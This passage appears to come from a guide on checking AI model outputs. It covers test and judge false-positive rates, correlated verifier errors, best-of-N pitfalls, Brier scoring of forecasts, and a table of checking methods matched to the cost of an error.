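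In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) measured the share of wrong programs that passed the basic tests. It was 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent for GPT-4o. This seems to be the opposite of the pattern Stroebl and colleagues found, but they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. That share can be lower for a stronger model because it writes fewer wrong programs. If the weak model were right 15 percent of the time and the strong one 90 percent (made-up figures), about 8 percent of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3 percent of the strong model's.

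A second, independent checker with the same 1 percent error rate would raise the 9 percent in the first example to 91 percent. But a second checker helps much less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7 to 53.4 percent, though on a set of science questions it reduced that share by a quarter.

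Making more attempts and choosing the answer with the highest score can give a worse answer than making fewer attempts. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that this can happen when the scores of wrong answers vary widely, because the highest scores then tend to go to wrong answers.

Checking can reduce the number of problems solved. When a coding agent had only one attempt at each task, filtering its solutions through a model judge lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the judge rejected some correct solutions. Iyengar recommends labelling a small sample of answers first and using it to decide how many attempts and checks to run. Plans chosen this way came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible plan, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

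### Forecasts and other claims that must wait

No budget can settle a five-year forecast today, but a user can still check whether the forecaster has been reliable. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a forecaster gave ten events an 80 percent chance and seven happened, the score is

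(7 × 0.2² + 3 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.22.

Lower is better, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25, so this forecaster did only slightly better than someone who claimed to know nothing.

A model released in 2026 can't have a record of five-year forecasts until 2031. Asking it about past events isn't a fair test if its training data includes the outcomes. The user can score its forecasts for the next month, but skill at short-term forecasts may not carry over to long-term ones.

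A forecast's inputs are usually easier to check than the forecast itself. Suppose an assistant predicts that a town of 46,000 people will pass 50,000 within five years, based on growth of 2 percent a year. That gives about 50,800 people, so the arithmetic is right. At 1.5 percent growth, the town would reach about 49,600. The forecast depends on growth staying above roughly 1.7 percent. The user can look up whether the 2 percent comes from ten ordinary years or from one year in which a factory opened.

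The user can also limit what depends on the forecast. If the town needs another school only above 50,000 people, the council could buy the land now and postpone building until the third year. By the assistant's figures, the population should be about 46,900 after one year. If it is still 46,000, the council learns early that the forecast is probably too high, and has lost little.

### Choosing a method

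The right-hand column is for errors that would cost more than the extra checking, or that nobody could undo.

| Claim | An error would cost little | An error would be expensive or permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, or an answer with a certificate | Run the check | Run it, and confirm that the inputs and the question are right |
| Formal proof | Compile it and list its axioms | Also replay it in independent checkers and have a specialist read the statement and definitions |
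| Code | Run tests that the model didn't write | Also prove the critical parts, search for attacks and release it in stages |
| Claim with a citation | Find the source and search it for the quotation | Read the passage in context, and look for retractions and later studies |
| Fact with no source | Run one search | Trace the fact to a record older than the copies, or don't rely on it |
| Summary of a dataset | Query the data for the main number | Have a person confirm that the queries cover every part of the claim |
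| Informal proof or argument | Ask another model for objections and check those | Have an expert read it all, or ask for a formal version |
| Thousands of similar claims | Check a random sample | Run a cheap checker on all of them, review what it flags, and sample both the passed claims and the most dangerous kinds |
| Forecast | Check the inputs | Also score the forecaster's record, commit in stages and set a date to look again |
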